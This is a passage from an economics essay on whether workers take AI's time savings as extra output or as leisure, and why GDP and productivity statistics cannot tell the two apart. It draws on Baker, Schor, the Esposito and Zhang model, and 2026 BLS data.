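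Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and pays 30% in tax, so an hour of leisure is worth $14 to her. She produces $800 of output a week, and AI saves her 48 minutes.

| Reinvestment share, r | Extra output per week | Value of the time she keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.33 | 0 | $16.33 |
| 0.4 | $6.53 | $6.72 | $13.25 |
| 0 | 0 | $11.20 | $11.20 |

When r is 0.4, GDP includes only about half of the benefit. When r is 0, GDP includes none of it, although the worker is $11.20 a week better off. The total benefit is highest when she reinvests all the saved time, because an extra hour's output is worth more than $20 while an hour of leisure is worth $14 to her. Most of that difference is due to the tax.

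These prices for free time are rough. A free hour at a desk is probably worth less than one at home, because a worker can't use it to go to the gym or collect her children. Many people also can't choose their hours. A salaried employee who already works sixty hours a week may value an hour off at far more than her wage, while a part-timer who wants more shifts may value it at almost nothing. Transport economists therefore ask travelers directly, as in the British rail study that valued a business traveler's hour of leisure at £17.80 more than an hour on the train.

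The calculation also assumes that she keeps her full pay. If her employer sends her home 48 minutes early and cuts her pay to match, she loses $11.20 after tax and gains leisure worth $11.20. The employer gets the same work for $16 less and keeps the whole gain.

Americans work about 270 billion hours a year, using round numbers of 150 million workers and 1,800 hours each. Saving 2.17% of that time would free 5.9 billion hours. If workers kept half of that, each would have about 20 more hours of leisure a year. At $14 an hour, the added leisure would be worth $41 billion in total, which is small relative to the U.S. economy.

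### Fewer hours or fewer workers

If a country needs fewer hours of work, it can shorten everyone's week or employ fewer people. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who treats 40% unemployment and a three-day working week as the same thing. He is right about total hours, since 60 people working five days a week and 100 people working three both provide 300 days of work a week.

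In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, the American economist Dean Baker (October 2026) argues for shorter working hours. He compares the 1,800 hours that the average American works each year with about 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. If AI raised productivity by a third within a decade, far more than almost any economist predicts, he calculates that Americans could produce the same output in 180 billion hours instead of 270 billion. All 150 million workers could then keep their jobs and work 1,200 hours a year.

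Baker's arithmetic is wrong, although the argument still holds. A one-third rise in productivity cuts the hours needed by a quarter, from 270 billion to 202.5 billion. Cutting them to 180 billion would take a 50% rise. The correct figure is 1,350 hours a year per worker, slightly above the German level. On a 30-hour week, that allows seven weeks off a year, not the twelve that Baker suggests.

His scenario also has a reinvestment share of zero, the opposite of the usual growth forecast. The table shows four possible outcomes of the same rise in productivity. The second row uses Boppart and colleagues' estimate that people take about a fifth of productivity gains as shorter hours.

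| What happens to the saved time | Workers | Hours per worker per year | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes into output | 150 million | 1,800 | +33% |
| People split it as they have in the past | 150 million | 1,700 | +26% |
| Everyone works shorter hours | 150 million | 1,350 | No change |
| Employers cut staff | 112.5 million | 1,800 | No change |

If Americans behaved as they have in the past, they would eventually work about as much as Canadians do now. The last two rows have the same output, total hours and labor productivity, but in one of them 37.5 million people have lost their jobs. A forecaster who projects only hours can't tell these cases apart.

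In practice, hours and jobs aren't interchangeable. Baker, in Common Dreams, offers "a crude approximation" that a 20% cut in average hours means 20% more jobs, but adds that the real world is never quite that simple. Keeping total hours constant would take 25% more workers. An accounting firm can't easily replace a fifth of each accountant's week with unemployed warehouse staff. Each extra employee also has to be recruited and trained, which makes it cheaper to have fewer people work longer. When France shortened its week to 35 hours, Chemin and Wasmer found no significant gain in employment.

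Employers' incentives mostly favor cutting staff over cutting hours. In Behavioral Scientist's *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, the sociologist Juliet Schor's explanation is that companies pay nothing extra when salaried employees work longer. In 2022, 44% of American employees were on salaries. Schor once estimated that moving from hourly pay to a salary adds a hundred or more hours to a person's working year. According to Fortune, executives are not sending workers home even where AI has cut eight hours of work to as little as two. Baker blames business interests for blocking shorter hours and sees this as a political problem with a simple solution. Schor's account suggests that an overtime law would have to cover salaried staff to have much effect.

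### How quickly the lost hours come back

Growth forecasts like Acemoglu's skip the period in which displaced workers look for something else to do. Esposito and Zhang model that period explicitly. In their model, a firm hands a task to AI only if computing power plus human checking costs less than a person. If AI takes over a share a of the tasks, and each hour of work it replaces still needs v hours of review and correction, the human time per unit of output falls from 1 to

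1 − (1 − v) × a

If AI takes over 20% of tasks and each hour it replaces requires 18 minutes of review, paid time falls by 14%, not 20%.

Total paid hours fall in Esposito and Zhang's model because firms take time to expand. If firms could expand instantly, lower costs would raise sales at once and hours wouldn't fall. When AI suddenly becomes more efficient, paid hours drop by 4.6%. When the same gain is spread over seven years, which Esposito and Zhang consider closer to actual adoption, hours fall by about 0.25% and recover after roughly seven years.

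The paper's subtitle refers to job losses, but the model counts paid hours, which can fall through fewer jobs, shorter weeks or both. With 150 million workers, a 4.6% drop could mean 6.9 million lost jobs or 1 hour 50 minutes off every 40-hour week. A 0.25% dip could mean 375,000 lost jobs or six minutes off the week. Whether hours end up above or below their starting point depends on the strength of the income effect, which economists dispute, as the disagreement over σ showed.

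Some of the time that AI frees may go into starting businesses, which payroll data miss at first. A programmer who spends her free evenings building a product doesn't show up in the data as a new job until she incorporates and hires. Esposito and Zhang found that between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of almost a million. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers. If AI follows the same pattern, early payroll figures will overstate job losses, because they count jobs at new firms later than job cuts at existing ones.

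So far the data can't confirm this. Through the first quarter of 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job creation or job losses. Their model predicts that result when adoption is gradual, but the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Other studies they cite found that business formation had risen by 10% to 20% in industries where AI helps with the work of founding a company.

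### The official productivity figures

Recent American productivity growth has been strong enough that AI may have contributed to it. Labor productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output growing at 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Single quarters are erratic, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the growth over the full year. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

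The St. Louis Fed survey implies that AI added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between late 2024 and mid-2026 if workers reinvested all the time they saved, and about 0.2 points if they kept half of it for themselves on the job. Either amount could account for part of the 0.7-point increase in annual growth since 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, so something else must explain part of it. Growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019, although AI use has risen. The two larger forecasts, at 1.8 points a year, would push growth above 3%, roughly the rate that Baker gives for the boom of 1947 to 1973. The annual figures do not show such an increase yet, though both forecasts cover a whole decade.

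Revisions to productivity data are about as large as AI's estimated effect. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. This revision and growth at the end of 2025 lifted average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point increase equals AI's whole estimated contribution if workers keep half of the saved time. BLS also raised its productivity growth figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, mainly because output had grown more than it first estimated.

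Even with perfect data on output and hours, economists couldn't tell what share of saved time is reinvested in work, because productivity rises equally whether a worker uses that time to produce more or goes home early without pay for it. To separate these cases, they would have to link the official figures to time diaries or individual firms' records.

Workers can afford shorter hours only if productivity gains reach their pay. According to the same release, hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0% over the past year, less than half as much as productivity, and labor's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Boppart and colleagues estimate that a 1% raise leads the average worker to shorten a 40-hour week by about five minutes.
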